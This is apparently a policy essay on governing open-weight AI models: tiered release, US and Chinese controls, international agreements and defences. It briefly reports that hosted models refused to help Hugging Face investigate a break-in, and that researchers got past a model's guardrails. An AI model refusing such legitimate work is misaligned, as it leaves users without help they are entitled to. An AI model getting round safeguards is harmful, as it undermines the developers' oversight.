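Another approach is to decide how openly developers may release each model. *Beyond the Binary*, a paper from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes that government AI safety institutes set risk thresholds and testing methods, and that developers test each model against the thresholds before release. Most models would stay open. If a model crossed a threshold but would be useful to science, only vetted researchers could download it, much as UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to medical data. Other users could experiment with it in a sandbox, a closed environment that doesn't give them the weights. The paper acknowledges that some future models may be too dangerous for any of these arrangements.

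Letting vetted users download a model is the weakest tier. Meta released its first LLaMA model in 2023 only to researchers it had approved, and the weights leaked in about a week. UK Biobank can survive an occasional breach because each one exposes only some people's records, but a single leaked copy of a model effectively makes the whole model public. A sandbox is much safer, but a model kept in one is, for practical purposes, a closed model.

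The scheme also works only if everyone joins. *Beyond the Binary* gives an example from 2025, when Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and added extra safeguards. DeepSeek's updated R1, which scored higher than Opus 4 on a general index, was free to download with few constraints. Licence terms don't make up for missing safeguards. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway.

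Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* would let any model, Chinese or American, onto the US market only if it passed tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control. Moonshot wants Microsoft, Amazon and Google to sell K3, so it would have a strong reason to submit the model for testing. A developer whose model failed could still publish the weights from Beijing, and extortion gangs could use them. If the developer had the model tested before publishing it, defenders would still learn early what it can do.

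Developers also limit access to their stronger models for business reasons. Webster thinks such reasons most likely explain why Alibaba sold the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 only through its own servers. With Qwen 3.8, Alibaba resumed publishing the weights of its strongest models and asked outside hosts for a share of their revenue. A safety rule that relied on companies withholding weights for business reasons would have stopped working within the year.

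### Restricting Chinese models and building American ones

American officials have spent much of 2026 arguing over Chinese open models. CEPA's *AI Confusion* divides them into two camps. One wants to restrict American companies' use of the models for national security reasons, and the other thinks restrictions would only help expensive closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), the administration objects to covert, industrial-scale distillation but is not treating all distillation as theft. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that the White House prefers banning particular models to banning them all.

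The US government could add open-model developers to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that American firms need a licence to supply. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June a panel of several agencies approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had listed none of the open-model developers over distillation. A listing would make it harder for DeepSeek to buy American chips and software, but it would not remove the copies of DeepSeek's weights that people have already downloaded.

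Congress is working on narrower bans, which were still proposals in October. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from using or buying Chinese models or software built on them. A clause in the Senate's defence bill would stop the Pentagon from using models from ten Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, or any model substantially derived from theirs by fine-tuning, distillation or merging. That clause would probably cover Cursor's Composer 2, which began as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and might cover the model that Thomson Reuters based on Alibaba's Qwen. American software firms would have to keep Chinese models out of the products they sell to the government, and may find it simpler to drop those models everywhere.

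Bans like these make sense as a defense against espionage and hidden faults in government systems, but they do little to prevent misuse, for the reason Amodei gave in July.

Zhou also describes the measures Anthropic took against distillation in October. It stopped users from editing a conversation's history to draw out Claude's reasoning, began detecting bulk extraction, and closed suspicious accounts or cut their quotas. Anthropic reports that these measures reduced the reasoning text that copiers could extract by 90 to 99%, with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. It asked other American companies to do the same, because copiers will otherwise go to the least protected service. So this control still depends on a few developers acting together, and each loses some sales by taking part.

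The United States is also trying to replace Chinese open models with its own. Reflection AI, a start-up in which Nvidia has invested about $800 million, released its first open-weight model, Beam, in early October. Beam has 501 billion parameters, with 23 billion active at a time, and is built for programming and agents. Meta and Amazon also have open models, Muse Spark Open and Ergo. American regulators could insist on testing an American developer's model before its release. But a hacker can download Beam as easily as GLM, so American open models may slow the spread of Chinese technology without slowing the spread of AI capabilities in general.

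### Would Beijing stop Chinese releases?

The Chinese government can stop Chinese companies from publishing weights. Webster infers that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. Open models have brought China goodwill, customers for its cloud companies and a way to undercut American firms that benefit from chip controls.

He considers what might change officials' minds. He doubts that they fear dissidents using open models, because China already monitors its internet so closely. A cyber disaster traced to a Chinese model seems to him more likely to sway them, since it would threaten Chinese systems and damage the country's reputation. A demonstration that a model can help make a new pathogen also seems more likely to do so. Even then, officials might keep allowing releases but require developers to filter their training data. They may also feel they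 have time, because the Americans are likely to run into any new danger first. In effect, the Chinese government has its own adaptation buffer, equal to the time by which its companies trail the Americans.

Signs that China might restrict AI exports grew stronger after the summer. RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites a Reuters report of 7 July that officials were discussing limits on Chinese models, possibly including open ones. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The revised list was a draft, open to comment until 15 November, but the Ministry of Commerce's notice, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), required companies to start registering such exports at once.

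Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, takes the draft's details from a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. The draft classes a model as large if it took more than 10^26 operations to train, has more than 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the global top ten for ability. Kimi K3 exceeds the parameter threshold, though it probably took fewer than 10^26 operations. GLM-5.3 has far too few parameters but might rank in the top ten. A ranking by ability covers efficient models that the American thresholds miss, though officials would have to choose which benchmarks to use.

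In practice, the draft is lenient towards open releases. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026) reports the commerce ministry's explanation that companies publishing AI technology as open source will get automatic licences, more or less on application. Technology already in the public domain is exempt. Companies may also sell access to a restricted model over the internet without an export licence. According to the CCTV-linked account, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration by late October and may keep publishing.

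The list is stricter about hacking. It would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restrict exports of AI-assisted technology for finding vulnerabilities. The ministry said that criminals or other non-state groups could use such tools to attack critical infrastructure. Nobody has yet explained whether the restriction covers a general model like GLM-5.3 that is very good at finding vulnerabilities. If it does, the ministry could refuse an export licence for the next such model.

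Catherine Thorbecke concludes in her Straits Times column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing is making clear it can shut off the flow of models, though it isn't doing so now. That seems right, because the government now has a register, a set of tests and a licence that it grants automatically, and it could end the automatic approval without writing new rules. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues had already warned in *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) that the state's support for open models might not last.

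If every Chinese developer stopped publishing, the lag would at first grow by only about three months, because Ergo, the best American open model, is about that far behind Kimi K3.1 Pro on Raschka's measure. The lag might then grow further, because other open developers learn from the methods that Chinese labs publish, but American companies could decide to fill the gap.

### Agreements between governments

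Many companies can now build strong models, but nearly all of them are American or Chinese. Mistral, in France, is the best-known exception. The American and Chinese governments could between them set rules for Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba, Meta, Amazon and Reflection. An agreement between two governments is also easier to keep than one among ten firms, at least in the cartel model, where each party must value the next period's payoff at least 50% as much as the current one if there are two parties, and 90% as much if there are ten.

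The two governments have only begun to talk about it. When the commerce ministry announced its draft, its spokesman said China wanted to work with other countries on the risks of AI spreading and of people losing control of it. Presidents Trump and Xi then discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, and China's account called for AI to stay "always under human control", according to Thorbecke's December column, *The AI arms race has a new front*. Neither phrase mentions open weights. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks, according to his office.

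A useful agreement on open models could be modest. Both governments could promise to test any model above an agreed level of ability before its developer publishes the weights, and to warn each other of what they find. Neither would have to ban anything or reveal how its models work. It would be harder for a government to stop a company from publishing a model that did badly in testing, when that company's models bring the government influence abroad. It would want proof that the other government was also blocking such releases. Published weights are easy to notice, so breaches of a release rule are much easier to detect than secret training runs.

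### Protecting the targets

These controls all delay the spread of an ability but don't stop it. Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, argues in her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* that the first company to reach an ability pays a great deal, but the cost then falls quickly for everyone else. A government trying to prevent the spread would therefore have to police more and more computers. She would instead use the adaptation buffer, the time before an ability spreads widely, to prepare.

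*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) sorts preparations for harmful uses of AI into those that avoid the use, defend against it or remedy the damage. For a hospital facing extortion by hackers, avoidance is police work against the gangs, defence is installing security fixes promptly, and remedy is keeping backups that the hospital can restore in a day. None of these requires knowing which model the attackers used or who made it.

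Biology has a more convenient place to intervene, which is the supply of genetic material. Someone who has learned from a model how to build a virus still needs this material, and many laboratories order theirs from specialised companies. Those companies can compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and check who the customer is. Screening fails if a customer finds a supplier that doesn't do it or makes the material in-house, and it can't easily recognise a dangerous sequence unlike any on record. But there are far fewer DNA suppliers than computers, and a country can require all the suppliers within its borders to screen orders. Detecting outbreaks early would help against both engineered and natural diseases.

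Computer security is harder because there are weak points in so many systems. In the earlier example of a flaw in hospital software, finding it took 60 days, but writing and installing the fix took 75. Open models can help everybody find flaws faster, but the time needed to fix them depends on small software companies, overworked technicians and machines that nobody can switch off. A government could reduce the harm from the next GLM by paying for that work now, without waiting for an agreement with China. This strategy does not cover dangers nobody has foreseen, and some known ones, such as an engineered pandemic, may do most of their damage before any remedy arrives.

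### The case against concentration

Some critics would reject the aim of keeping strong AI in a few hands even if it were achievable. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that if AI becomes essential to the economy, everyone outside a few large firms will have to rent it on those firms' terms, which the essay calls digital feudalism. Customers can't inspect a closed model for hidden faults or adapt it deeply to their own work, and they have to trust the supplier's promise to keep their data private.

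Events in 2026 support parts of this. In June, the US government suspended foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a report that researchers had got past Mythos 5's guardrails. That one decision affected customers around the world who had done nothing wrong. In another case, described by the Atlantic Council, hosted models blocked the model-sharing site Hugging Face from investigating a break-in on its own systems, and it finished the analysis with a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers. The higher price of closed models' tokens points the same way, though some of the difference pays for better models.

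A more serious worry than high prices is that a company that alone controlled the strongest AI, or a government that controlled the company, could use it to spy on people, manipulate them or shut out rivals. The safeguards that let a lab monitor its users and cut off their access are the same tools that such a company would need.

Most people who favour keeping the strongest models in few hands want to restrict much less than their critics suppose. Amodei wrote in July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. Supporters also argue that keeping models in few hands makes mistakes easier to correct. A government can fine a company that abuses its position, break it up or force it to open its service to competitors, but it can't take back a published model. This argument is strong unless the government and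 the company are working together.

Open models only partly protect people from the power of a few developers, since most people would still depend on a host for the biggest models. Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that China is giving its models away to sell the technology around them, which leaves users dependent on Chinese suppliers. An open model that trails the frontier by four months also does little to restrain a lab that is misusing a much stronger model it has not released. Cheap open models protect people well against overcharging and sudden loss of service, but outside inspectors with access to a lab's unreleased models would probably do more against an abuse of power at the frontier.

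Both sides in this argument have commercial interests. The Decoder notes that many companies behind the July letter supporting open weights earn money from open models or want to weaken Anthropic and OpenAI, while Anthropic sells only closed models.

The AI Frontiers essay would let the government require outside tests before release and a written decision that accounts for foreseeable risks. Amodei and the Just Security proposal also want compulsory tests, but they disagree with the essay about what should happen when the results are unclear. The essay would allow every release unless good evidence shows an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures can't reduce, whereas a precautionary regulator would hold the model back until someone had shown that it was safe.

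The essay's case for permitting releases by default rested partly on the claim, made in August 2025, that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. GLM-5.3 has made that claim out of date for hacking, but permitting releases by default still looks sound for most other uses.

Delaying a release also seems less harmful than the essay suggested. Open models trailed the frontier throughout 2026 but still processed most of the tokens on OpenRouter, so customers evidently got much of the benefit of competition from models a few months old. Holding back the occasional model with a dangerous new ability for six months would take away little of that benefit. Small security teams that can't get approval for a restricted model would lose most, because they would have to defend themselves with weaker ones. A regulator could make up for much of this by giving these teams early access,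 but it would first need a faster way to vet them than the labs have.
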